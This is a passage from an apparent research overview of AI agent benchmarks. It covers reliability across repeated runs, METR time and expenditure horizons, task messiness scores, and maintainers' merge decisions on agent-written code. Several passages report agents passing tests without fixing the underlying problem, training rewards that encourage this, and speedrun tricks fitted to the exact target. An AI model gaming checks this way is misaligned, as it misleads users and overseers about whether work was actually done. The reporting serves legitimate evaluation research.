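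Several 2026 benchmarks report pass^k for strong models. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) covers 507 business-workflow tasks with 20 runs each. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 frontier models on 45 tasks that junior auditors do, and each model attempted each task eight times. A run counted as a success only if it met every applicable criterion in a rubric averaging ten checks. The table also includes an older τ-bench result for GPT-4o on retail customer service, as quoted in *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026).

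| Source | Model | Runs | Average success | All runs succeed | If runs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 58% | 47% | under 0.01% |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | GPT-5.2 | 20 | 46% | 12% | under 0.01% |
| Huang and colleagues | best of 11 | 8 | 69% | 44% | 5% |
| Khanal and colleagues | GPT-4o | 8 | 61% | 25% | 2% |

In every row, agents repeat their successes far more often than they would if runs were independent, but some models are much more consistent than others. GPT-5.2 failed all 20 runs on 77 of the business tasks, passed all 20 on only 44, and had mixed results on the other 386. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, solved 94% of the tasks at least once but had a pass^20 of only 18%. By contrast, about four-fifths of GPT-6 Astra's average success comes from tasks it solves almost every time.

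Stronger models seem to improve more in how consistently they solve tasks than in how many they can solve at all. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) ran 19 models five times on each of 467 tasks that require chains of calls to software services. Every model solved 85% to 92% of the tasks at least once, but the share solved all five times ranged from 42% to 86%. Requiring success in all five runs, instead of averaging across them, lowered GPT-5.4 mini's score by 26 points and the frontier models' scores by only 1.8 to 3.8.

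*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) found a similar result when comparing two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, on diagnosing the causes of software faults. The share of cases solved at least once in three runs was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher for Sol than for Luna, but the share solved in some runs and missed in others was 7–8% for Sol, compared with 32–36% for Luna.

Retries help less when a model is more consistent. With Sol, three tries can help only in the 7–8% of cases where its results vary, and retrying won't fix its other failures. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) reports an extreme case. On one class of decisions, 11 of 13 agents didn't get a single task fully right in all three attempts, and the same failures kept recurring.

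The pattern isn't universal. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), which tests coding agents, agents solve two to three times as many tasks at least once in three runs as they solve in all three. All these studies repeat identical tasks, whereas an employer's next invoice or bug report differs from the last, so pass^k probably overstates how dependable an agent would be on a stream of similar work.

### Decline over long tasks

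The studies that vary task length mostly use weaker models. Khanal and colleagues tested ten open models on 396 tasks, with three repeats. The tasks ranged from under five minutes to over two hours of estimated human time. The models' average partial-credit score on software tasks fell from 0.90 in the shortest group to 0.44 in the longest, while on document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Partial credit measures how much of a task gets done, so these scores are weak evidence about consistency, but they show that human time predicts difficulty much better in software than in document processing.

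*Staying on Task* (Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg, 2026) tested open-weight models on long lists of simple items, such as sums to work out or codes to sort. Averaged over seven models, accuracy per item fell by 63% as the combined input and output grew from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). DeepSeek V4 Flash did best at the longest setting, with 55% of items correct, but it finished only 17% of documents without an error. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning or set it as low as they could, and gave the models no tools. A current agent would probably write a short program for most of these jobs.

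*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine older or smaller models on following a hidden chain of links that they had to inspect one at a time. Seven succeeded every time when the chain had two steps, but none succeeded more than a third of the time when it had 16. GPT-4o mini went from 100% at four steps to 20% at eight and 7% at 16. On the paper's other tasks, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. That fits Zhao's tentative finding that the risk of failure rises as a task goes on, but results from these models on these puzzles are weak evidence about agents that can now do a day's programming.

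### The expenditure horizon

Some work has no natural threshold for success. If the task is to speed up a program, for example, a 1% gain is useful, and so is half of that. For such problems METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to find easy gains cheaply and then stall, so they achieve more than people on budgets below the horizon and less on budgets above it. The agent's spending includes failed attempts and the computing time for experiments, so the measure already includes the cost of retrying.

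METR estimated how much human work it takes to improve on records in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. It concluded that people need about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each record. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500.

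Six models then started from the record of March 2026 and spent up to $10,000 each. After METR re-ran their solutions to remove lucky timings, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 showed no real progress, so their expenditure horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest speedup, about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1% and a horizon of $2,300. All of these horizons are small compared with the $250,000 of labour that METR estimates people have put into the contest.

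The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If a 1% improvement by people costs $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon drops to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that account for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He rejected some of the others as brittle tricks fitted to the exact target.

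METR points out that the measure stops working once agents no longer fall behind at large budgets, because the two curves never cross. Some research work may be approaching that point. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models design experiments for eight AI research problems, and a separate coding agent carried them out. Claude Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less computing than the best human expert on each task to reach the same score (interval 1.15 to 4.37), and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The problems were deliberately easy to verify and gave quick feedback, which favours agents.

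### Work that tolerates 50% and work that doesn't

A 50% success rate is good enough when a test or a quick look shows whether a result is right, and a wrong result does no harm. Speeding up code is one example. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants in the speedrun, and the useless ones cost only the money spent trying them. A 50% success rate can also be enough for diagnosing a fault, if an engineer can confirm the cause in a minute, or for writing a first draft that an expert would have read closely anyway.

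An agent needs a higher success rate when checking takes nearly as long as doing the work. If the check on the $200 task cost $120, the agent would need to succeed 65% of the time even if the checker caught every failure. Reconciling a long ledger is often this slow to check, since one wrong record can spoil the result and finding it may mean going through every record again.

Work that takes effect before anyone can check it, such as paying suppliers, changing a live database or giving a patient a drug, needs a much higher success rate. If an attempt costs $10, nobody checks the result and each failure costs $2,000, the $200 task needs a 90.5% success rate, rising to 99.9% if each failure costs $200,000. Employers can sometimes avoid this by separating out the irreversible step, so that the agent prepares the payments and a person approves them. This lowers the required rate again but adds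 work for reviewers, whose time is also limited.

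## What the messiness scores show

An agent that completes half of METR's four-hour tasks may do much worse on four-hour tasks at work, because work is usually messier. Instructions can be vague, there may be no test of whether a result is right, and other people may change things while the agent is working. Kwa and colleagues estimated how much this matters by scoring METR's longer tasks for messiness. They found that agents did worse on the messier tasks, but success on those tasks was rising about as fast as on the cleaner ones.

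The lower success rate on messier tasks shortens the time horizon by some factor. The researchers detected no difference in trend between messier and less messy tasks, and this result matters more for forecasts. Both results come from fairly tidy tasks and from models released in 2025 or earlier.

### The 16 factors

The idea of scoring messiness came partly from reading transcripts of failed runs. In two of the tasks that were hardest for their length, the agent had to guess a hidden function, and every probe had a cost. In a cybersecurity exercise, agents had to open a file with an unknown text encoding. They tried one encoding after another, and none ran the standard command that identifies the encoding. Kwa and colleagues concluded that agents struggle when feedback is unclear or they have to look for information.

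METR listed 16 features that it expected to make real-world tasks harder than its own tasks and to affect how well agents do. Two contractors and a researcher marked each feature as present or absent in the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. A task's messiness score is the number of features present. The single-step tasks that take under a minute have no score.

Some factors concern limited resources and actions that are hard to undo. A task gets a point if success depends on careful use of a limited resource, such as a fixed number of guesses, and another if the agent can't easily return to the starting state. It also gets a point if a worker at the 20th percentile in the field would have more than a 20% chance of making an irreversible mistake in the first half of the task.

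Other factors concern the agent's environment. It may change even when the agent does nothing, or make it hard to tell whether the agent's own actions caused an effect. An opponent may exploit weak play, or the agent may have to coordinate with others in real time.

Four factors concern how the result is judged. The scoring may not be fully automated, or the instructions may omit some of the scoring criteria. The agent may have no easy way to check its answer. A result may meet every stated condition and still be useless, such as a small language model that reaches the required accuracy but takes a minute to produce each word. This last factor counts only if the scoring checks for such problems.

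The remaining five are whether the task comes from an unsimplified real-world source, requires information the agent couldn't know in advance, involves a novel situation, requires the agent to modify itself or build itself a new tool, and requires it to improve its own performance permanently across many tasks.

The table below scores two tasks as an illustration; the scores are not METR's. One task is METR's 56-minute data-conversion task. The other is an invented but ordinary job in which a developer has to find out why an online shop sometimes charges customers twice and fix the problem.

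| Factor | Data conversion | Double charges |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world source, not simplified | yes | yes |
| Limited resource | no | no |
| Hard to reset | no | yes |
| Irreversible mistake likely early on | no | no |
| Changing environment | no | yes |
| Hard to tell what caused an effect | no | yes |
| Opponent exploits mistakes | no | no |
| Real-time coordination | no | no |
| Scoring not fully automatic | no | yes |
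| Scoring not fully explained | no | yes |
| Must be useful beyond the stated conditions | no | yes |
| No ready way to check the answer | no | yes |
| Needs new information | no | yes |
| Novel situation | no | no |
| Self-modification | no | no |
| Self-improvement | no | no |
| **Score** | **1** | **9** |

Customers keep ordering while the developer works, and a fall in complaints could mean that the fix worked or that fewer people ordered. The shop wouldn't accept a fix that stopped the double charges but also blocked valid orders. Several of these marks are debatable. A rater could give the data conversion a second point because the agent has to work out the rules from examples, or give the repair a tenth point if an early mistake seemed likely enough.

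### Lower success on messier tasks

The HCAST and RE-Bench tasks have an average messiness score of 3.2, and none scores above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, depending on the paper. Even the invented repair job falls outside the range of their data.

To separate messiness from length, METR compared agents' success on each task with the success its curve predicts for a task of that length. It fitted a straight line relating this gap to the messiness score on the HCAST tasks. Each extra point of messiness lowered success by roughly 8.1% (b = −0.081). Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.251), so other factors explain most of what makes one task harder than another of the same length.

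The paper is unclear about what the 8.1% is a percentage of. In the caption of the relevant chart, the gap is observed success minus predicted success, which makes the effect 8.1 percentage points. In an appendix, that difference is divided by predicted success, which would make the effect 8.1% of the predicted rate. If predicted success is 50%, the effect under the second definition is about 4 percentage points.

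The choice makes a big difference to the horizon. The next table is for a task as long as the agent's 50% horizon, assuming that METR's curve is right for tasks of average messiness. The slope of 0.6 converts a lower success rate into a shorter horizon.

| Messiness score | Success, if the effect is in percentage points | Horizon shrinks | Success, if it is a share of the predicted rate | Horizon shrinks |
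|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 (average) | 50% | – | 50% | – |
| 5 | 35% | 2 times | 43% | 1.4 times |
| 8 (suite's maximum) | 11% | 11 times | 31% | 2.6 times |
| 9 | 3% | 55 times | 27% | 3.3 times |
| 15 | below zero | – | 2% | 80 times |

On the percentage-point reading, the straight line must fail well before a score of 15, because a success rate can't fall below zero. Kwa and colleagues call it a linear approximation for showing the rough size of the effect. The rows for scores of 9 and 15 extrapolate beyond any task they scored. If horizons double every 131 days, a score of 8, which is within the suite's range, would delay a milestone by about 15 months on the first reading and six months on the second.

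The estimated effect of messiness on the models in the data is probably too large. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they chose factors partly because they thought current models would find them difficult, and that every factor should make a task harder. They therefore expect the score to correlate more strongly with failure than a neutral measure of messiness would.

Errors in the human times could also exaggerate the effect. Messier tasks in the suite tend to be longer, and people often fail the longest ones. METR averages only the successful attempts, which probably makes those tasks look shorter than they are. Agents would then fall short of the curve's prediction on long, messy tasks even if messiness made no difference.

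### A similar rise in success

Kwa and colleagues also compared progress on the messier half of the tasks with progress on the cleaner half. In both halves, success rates on tasks that take people less than an hour rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. The researchers found no sign of a plateau or of much slower progress on the messier tasks.

The trend in time horizons matters more than their level because lowering every horizon by a constant factor only delays each milestone by a fixed time. Kwa and colleagues start their example from o1, an OpenAI model with a 39-minute horizon, and assume a doubling time of 218 days. Halving the starting horizon would delay reaching a one-month horizon by only 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

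An equal rise in percentage points doesn't necessarily mean equal growth in horizons. With a slope of 0.6, a rise from 10% to 50% success corresponds to 3.7 doublings of the horizon, while a rise from 30% to 70% corresponds to 2.8. The messier half had lower success rates throughout, so its horizon may have grown a little faster.

But a real difference could easily go undetected with so little data. Dividing the 104 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks by both length and messiness leaves an average of only 26 in each group, and the suite has very few short tasks with high messiness scores. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 failed all of the messier tasks, so there is no trend on those tasks to compare before 2023.

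The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) charted the two halves only for 2023 and 2024. The later version extends the chart into 2025 and reaches the same conclusion. Kwa and colleagues explain in the first version that they designed these checks to detect large differences in trend. They don't rule out meaningfully slower progress on the tasks AI would have to do to automate software engineers' jobs.

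### What the score leaves out

METR's tasks are nearly uniform in some of the most important ways they differ from ordinary work. A program grades every task, and none involves working with another autonomous agent. Few HCAST tasks require the agent to use a limited resource sparingly, and very few penalise a single mistake. The environment mostly stays the same unless the agent changes it.

If almost no task in the suite requires real-time coordination, we can't use the regression to estimate how much coordination lowers success. The 8.1% therefore mostly reflects the factors that do vary within the suite. Applying it to a job full of meetings and handovers assumes that the missing factors lower success about as much. METR has studied one of these missing factors separately, by having people judge whether agents' results were usable.

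The score also gives every factor the same weight. A task gets one point for requiring an agent to improve its own general abilities, and one point for having no ready way to check an answer. Two tasks with a score of 4 might have no factor in common, and an agent could find one much harder than the other. Estimating a separate weight for each of the 16 factors would be difficult with only about a hundred tasks.

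Messiness can affect people and agents in opposite ways. In one HCAST task, the solver has to find a fact in a collection of research documents. METR made a messier version by replacing the folder names with random numbers, giving the files meaningless names and no longer saying which report held the answer. The time people needed rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%.

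The original instructions mentioned the "AR report", and o1 often searched for that phrase. The document was called the "ARA report", so the search found nothing and o1 guessed. When the instructions omitted the phrase, o1 searched more broadly and found the report more often. There were only about a hundred runs across both versions, so the improvement could be chance. Still, the messiness clearly didn't hurt o1's performance the way it hurt people's.

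### The objection that the tasks are unrealistic

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. One reason he gives is that the tasks are contrived, and he cites differences from real work that METR itself lists, such as automatic scoring and unchanging environments. He notes that no model in METR's chart succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of tasks, and thinks there is a strong case for making that chart METR's main result.

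The 30% figure can't apply to the messier tasks of under an hour, since success on those rose by 40 points. It must describe either the longer messier tasks or all of the messier ones. Either way, it would be a poor guide to the effect of messiness alone, because the messier tasks also take longer. A low success rate at one date also doesn't show that progress on messy tasks is slow.

Witkin also raises the possibility that models memorised some of the answers. He identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families METR used, and 11 of them had public solutions. If those tasks also tend to be less messy, memorisation could explain part of the gap between clean and messy tasks. He doesn't claim this, and testing it would require comparing the list of tasks that have public solutions with the messiness scores.

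In a METR note from January 2026, one of the original paper's main authors concedes that messiness and poorly defined goals are among the ways in which real work differs from the benchmark. The author adds that gradable tasks tend to overstate models' real-world performance because AI companies can train models on any task that a program can grade, and do so extensively. To avoid this, METR would have to make its gradable tasks more realistic than the companies' own, which is hard.

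The same note admits that it is unclear what very long horizons mean. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months require collaboration. An AI system with a three-year horizon might be able to replace someone on a three-year project if it got normal feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the whole job alone. METR has no tasks with back-and-forth between an agent and a person, so its data can't show which is true. The author still stands by the long-run trend on software and research tasks.

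A commenter on Witkin's essay in Transformer, a publication about AI, argues that the graph clearly contains some signal and that critics should write down exactly how far they expect the trend to carry over to other work. One such prediction is that progress on messy tasks will lag behind progress on clean ones. METR found no such lag up to May 2025, which is some evidence against the critics' objection, but only for tasks with a messiness score of 8 or less.

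Witkin's objection is much stronger for work like the double-charging repair or a research paper. METR has no scored tasks of that kind, so the evidence has to come from other sources, such as AI companies' records of their own projects.

### Newer models and tasks

METR doesn't appear to have published messiness scores for Time Horizon 1.1 or repeated the comparison with newer models. Its log of updates up to May 2026 includes new models and a correction to the curve fitting, but no new messiness scores. Many tasks in the revised suite are new or changed, so the old average score of 3.2 may no longer apply.

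Kwa and colleagues warned that adjustments based on their factors might work less well for models released long before or after their analysis. For example, newer models may be better at looking for information but still struggle with unstated goals. The 8.1% figure would then be too high for some kinds of messiness and too low for others.

The comparison also ends in May 2025, so it covers little of the period of faster growth that began in 2024. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this growth may come from training models to act as agents by rewarding successful outcomes. If that training helps most on tasks that a program can grade, progress on clean and messy work could diverge as companies do more of it.

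Nguyen and Fithian have estimated how difficult each of the 228 tasks in the newer suite is for AI. Their model uses how long the task takes humans and the task's family, but not messiness, and they assume that the tasks represent real ones. With messiness scores for these tasks, researchers could check whether messy tasks are harder for AI than others of the same length, and whether that gap has changed across the 26 models in the data. METR would probably have to do the scoring itself, because it keeps most of the tasks private so that models can't train on them.

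## Work that a program cannot score: usable results and judgment

An agent can pass every test in a benchmark and still produce work that its user won't accept. Algorithmic scoring, in which a program scores the result, covers only what someone thought to include in the program. In holistic scoring, people decide whether they could use the result as it stands. METR says that agents perform substantially worse under holistic scoring. Its time horizons rely on algorithmic scoring, so they don't reflect this difference.

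Suppose a company asks an agent to make its booking form accept European dates, with the day first, as well as American ones. The tests enter 25/12/2026 and a few similar dates, and the code handles them all. But the form now reads every date as European, so an American customer who types 03/04 for 4 March gets a booking for 3 April. The agent has also duplicated a function from elsewhere in the project, written no tests of its own and left the documentation unchanged. This work would pass the original tests, but the company would reject it for misreading the request, and the other faults would make the code harder to maintain.

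An algorithmic score can be too low as well as too high, because good work can fail the tests. OpenAI points out that developers of open-source software write tests to validate one specific change, so the tests can be too strict for a solution that works differently.

Automatic scoring also limits which tasks get into a benchmark. In a passage that Witkin quotes, METR acknowledges that it tends to make tasks less open-ended and to reduce the need for "sensible value judgments". Lee notes that people at work might not agree on whether a task was done well.

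### Would maintainers merge the code?

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) compared the two kinds of scoring on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects, using agents built on models from early 2025. The researchers spent a few hours improving the agents' instructions, mostly on how to test their solutions and submit them properly.

The researchers then picked one run per task at random and reviewed the code by hand to judge whether the project could merge (adopt) it without substantial extra work (METR, 2025). They looked for five kinds of failure, including incorrect core functionality and inadequate tests, and compared their verdicts with the results of a reference set of tests. The agents often got the core functionality right, but poor test coverage, formatting or general quality made their code hard to use as it stood.

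With only 18 runs, any percentage from this study is imprecise. If nine of the 18 had succeeded, the 95% confidence interval would run from 26% to 74%. The models it tested are also old, so the study is better evidence that a gap existed than of its current size.

In March 2026, a larger study by METR (2026) followed, using agents' solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that gives agents real problems from open-source projects and runs tests on the code they submit. The agents dated from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025. According to The Decoder, Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush of METR had four developers review 296 AI-generated contributions. All four were active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx or pytest, who help decide what code those projects accept.

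Maintainers sometimes reject good code, so the researchers also had them review human-written contributions and used the results to adjust for this noise. After the adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI-generated solutions that passed the tests. LeadDev puts the share between half and two-thirds, depending on the model.

The reasons for rejection included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the project and failures of core functionality. The Decoder reports that many of the rejections were because the agent had passed the tests without fixing the underlying problem, not because of style. This is more serious than the missing tests and untidy formatting found in the 2025 study, since a user who trusted the tests would believe the problem was solved.

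On average, the share of solutions that maintainers would merge was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, according to a summary on daily.dev. For an agent that passes 48% of the time, a 24-point gap means maintainers would merge half of its passing solutions. With METR's average slope of 0.6, a fall from 48% to 24% corresponds to a horizon about 3.5 times shorter. If horizons double every 131 days, that delays each milestone by about eight months. This conversion is rough because the slope comes from METR's own suite, whose tasks differ from those in SWE-bench.

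The conversion also assumes that maintainers accept a larger share of an agent's passing solutions when tasks are shorter. If they rejected half of them at every length, at most 50% of the agent's results would be usable, and it would have no meaningful 50% horizon for mergeable code. Maintainers probably do accept a larger share of very short changes, but estimating that horizon would require merge decisions across a wide range of task lengths.

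METR doesn't claim that its result shows a fundamental limit on what agents can do. Each agent submitted its solution without any feedback, while a human developer would normally revise the code after a review. The cost of a rejection depends on how much work the repair takes. In the earlier example of a $200 task, an attempt costs $10 and a check costs $50. If a person can repair every rejected result for $60, delegating costs at most $120, even if no result is usable as it stands. If the agent has misunderstood the problem and a person has to start again, the cost rises to $260.

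### Are usable results improving as fast as test scores?

METR's data suggest that merge rates may be rising more slowly than benchmark scores, although daily.dev describes this finding as weaker than the one about the gap. A slower rise would matter more for forecasts than the gap itself.

Merge rates can grow more slowly than pass rates even if the quality of passing code doesn't fall. Suppose maintainers always accept half of the solutions that pass the tests. If the pass rate rises from 40% to 60%, the merge rate rises from 20% to 30%. If the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles, the horizon for passing tests doubles about 1.4 times, while the horizon for mergeable code doubles about 0.9 times. For the two horizons to grow at the same rate, maintainers would have to accept a growing share of the code that passes.

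The NanoGPT speedrun, the contest METR used to measure expenditure horizons, provides some evidence from newer models. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the contest's maintainer estimated that about 70% of the AI agents' ideas could in principle be integrated, though many weren't very original. He praised one low-level optimization by GPT-5.5. His 70% estimate isn't comparable to the roughly 50% acceptance rate in the SWE-bench study, because he was assessing ideas for a contest with one clear goal, while the SWE-bench maintainers were deciding whether to merge specific code into software that many people use.

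### Designing evaluations and rating arguments

Maintainers usually know what a piece of code is for, even if they disagree about its quality, but researchers often have to decide what is worth doing. METR's November 2026 update included tasks that require this kind of judgment and are relevant to automating AI research. Newsroom America describes two of them.

In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored the designs. Such designs are hard to score with a program because they can meet every formal requirement and still measure the wrong thing or be easy to cheat. METR employees didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier.

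These two verdicts can both be true if METR's bar is lower than what its staff would need to use a design in their own work. A design rated "borderline above the bar" may not be close to useful.

It would also help to know how often METR's staff find human-designed evaluations useful, since researchers discard many of their own ideas too. In the NanoGPT speedrun, for instance, two leading human contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. A model whose designs are all useless is clearly behind an experienced researcher, but the size of the gap depends on how many of the researcher's designs are useful.

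In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and fell short of human performance. This kind of judgment is easier to measure because a program can compare a model's ratings with existing human ratings. But people disagree about philosophical arguments, so even a very good judge wouldn't match every rating. A model could also learn to predict the raters' preferences without being able to produce a good argument.

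METR (2026) used a similar task in September, when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before Anthropic released it. The task, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, draws on a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. It was one of five in the evaluation, which also included a limited-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun. METR had access for 10 business days and wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic.

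Diario TI's *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5* reports that METR found moderate gains over Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model released three weeks earlier, but no sudden jump. On long tasks, METR also saw weaknesses that a human specialist would probably have avoided, and it thought it unlikely that Opus 5.5 could fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the model as "far from substituting" for the company's research scientists and engineers.

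METR did the evaluation under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. This influence over the wording is a reason for caution, but the conclusion about full automation fits the November results, in which the same model was only borderline at designing evaluations.

### Why checkable work might improve faster

One explanation for these results is that AI companies can train models more easily on work that a program can check. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds, which makes the behavior that led to success more likely. This requires a huge number of attempts, so scoring each one has to be quick and inexpensive. A test suite can check code in seconds, but it might take months to find out whether a new research direction is worthwhile.

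The training can also miss qualities that users care about. If the reward depends only on passing tests, it doesn't encourage a model to update the documentation or write code that other people can easily change. The model may even learn to write code that passes the tests without fixing the problem, like many of the solutions that maintainers rejected.

Benchmarks tend to use the same kind of task, because they also need an easy way to score many runs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that this biases them towards clear-cut work. If the argument from checkability is right, the time horizon mostly measures performance on the kind of work where AI improves fastest.

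Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures of AI capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Progress on another benchmark, WeirdML V2, hadn't accelerated in the same way, and Epoch thinks this may be because recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on that benchmark's setup. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML V2 data from before reasoning models, too little to reliably detect a change.

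The main reply is that skills learned on checkable tasks may carry over to other work. Debugging software requires forming hypotheses, testing them and catching mistakes, as does research. Companies can also use programs to check some aspects of quality, such as formatting and how much of the code the tests cover, so training could fix many of the faults METR found in 2025. It would be harder to train a model this way to interpret a vague request or judge whether an evaluation is worth building.

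The improvement on evaluation design is some evidence that gains on checkable tasks carry over to other work, since people had to score those designs. But it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training on checkable tasks, because companies can also train models on human ratings. The improvement was a single step on a verbal scale, so we can't compare its speed with the growth of time horizons.

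Results from inside OpenAI also don't fit a simple divide between checkable and uncheckable work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing code for running models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. Infrastructure code is generally easier to test than a message to colleagues, so if only checkability mattered, agents would do better on infrastructure. The communication tasks may have been shorter or easier, and users may be more forgiving of an imperfect message than of faulty code.

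There is fairly strong evidence that agents are worse at producing usable work than at passing tests, at least for open-source software and models up to late 2025. The evidence on whether this gap is growing is much weaker. Kwa and colleagues found similar progress on cleaner and messier tasks, but a program graded both groups, so their result can't show whether the gap is growing. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

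Even a modest difference in growth rates would quickly widen the gap between the two horizons. If the horizon for passing tests doubled every four months and the horizon for usable work every six, the first would grow 64-fold in two years and the second 16-fold. A gap that began at a factor of 3.5 would grow to 14.

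## Whose hours are counted: newcomers, experts and uncertain human times

A two-hour task in METR's suite takes two hours for a skilled person who is new to the project. METR suggests picturing a new hire or a freelance contractor, and says its human times probably overestimate how long an expert would need. People usually have far more background knowledge in their own jobs than a newcomer would, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can do what an experienced employee does in two hours.

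Kwa and colleagues use "context" to mean background knowledge that experienced employees use but that is neither in the task description nor known to most outside experts. Someone who maintains a piece of software may guess the cause of a bug from earlier bugs, know which file to open, and know whether the organisation wants a quick patch or a thorough repair. A contractor has to work these things out or do without them.

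METR designs its tasks to need little context, but this only partly removes the newcomer's disadvantage. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to do port forwarding. On tasks of five to 15 minutes, reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer took up 25–75% of the time.

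Skill has the opposite effect. METR's contractors are probably much better than the average software engineer, which makes the measured task lengths shorter. Engineers at AI companies would be faster still, according to a METR note, so a time horizon based on their working times would be shorter.

### Contractors and maintainers on the same code

Kwa and colleagues used five issues from one of METR's own code repositories to measure the effect of context. One issue contained two separate pieces of work, so there were six tasks. The maintainers had resolved the issues during their ordinary work, and METR then had outside contractors attempt them. METR reports contractor times for four of the six tasks.

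| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a plotting step that crashes | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min |
| Correct the weighting in a resampling step | 20 min | 113 min | 6 | 93 min |
| One part of the two-part issue | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 min |

According to the paper, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. This range is only a rough guide because it comes from four comparisons in one repository. The contractor on the resampling task submitted code that still needed changes, so finished code would have taken longer than 113 minutes.

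METR ran three AI models from 2024 on the same issues, and maintainers scored the results as they would a colleague's code. The next table compares the average scores on the four timed tasks with the predictions of METR's curve, given each model's horizon at the time and a slope of 0.6.

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted from maintainer times | Predicted from contractor times | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
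| GPT-4o | 9 min | 56% | 13% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 29 min | 76% | 28% | 36% |
| o1 | 39 min | 80% | 33% | 43% |

The scores give partial credit, so they aren't quite success rates, but they are much closer to the predictions from contractor times. Maintainers needed only five minutes to add the comments, yet the models failed all of their roughly 30 attempts at that task. If o1's 39-minute horizon is in contractor time, dividing it by 5 to 18 gives two to eight minutes in maintainer time.

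METR's contractors often struggled because they didn't know the tools, and one had to ask what DVC, a program for managing data, was. The models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase. Newer models may be better at this, and a company can give an agent documentation that the contractors didn't have.

The choice of human also changes whether delegation pays. Maintainers took 3.5 minutes on average to review an attempt. If a maintainer could do the job in five minutes, an agent whose attempts cost nothing would still need to succeed 70% of the time to save any labour. If the alternative were a contractor who needed 81 minutes, about 4% would be enough. (Easier issues were quicker to review, so 70% is probably somewhat too high for a five-minute job.)

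### How insiders' estimates steepened a trend

Human times can also distort the growth rate, as happened when Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified. The human times for this benchmark are estimates, not measurements. Annotators judged how long each problem would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, then placed it in a range such as under 15 minutes or one to four hours.

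Using these estimates, Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every 70 days. On METR's own tasks, the doubling time for models released in 2024 was 143 days.

To check the estimates, METR had contractors attempt six of the problems. Four had been estimated to take under 15 minutes, a range the researchers had converted to a typical length of 3.9 minutes. The contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on these, and the geometric mean of 33 minutes was more than eight times the estimate. The other two had been estimated to take one to four hours. They took between two and three hours, close to the assumed two hours.

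Weak models mostly solve easy problems, so underestimating how long those problems take people makes the models' horizons too short. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks. For o1, a much stronger model, the figures were 51 and 39 minutes. From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon doubled 5.9 times on SWE-bench Verified but only 2.6 times on METR's tasks.

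Kwa and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for the faster trend, but six problems are too few to show how much of the difference it explains. An error that is large for short tasks and small for long ones makes growth look faster, whereas a constant error does not. The annotators weren't necessarily wrong, though, because they were estimating times for someone who already knew the code. Horizons measured in such a person's hours may really have grown faster.

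### Converting a 16-hour horizon

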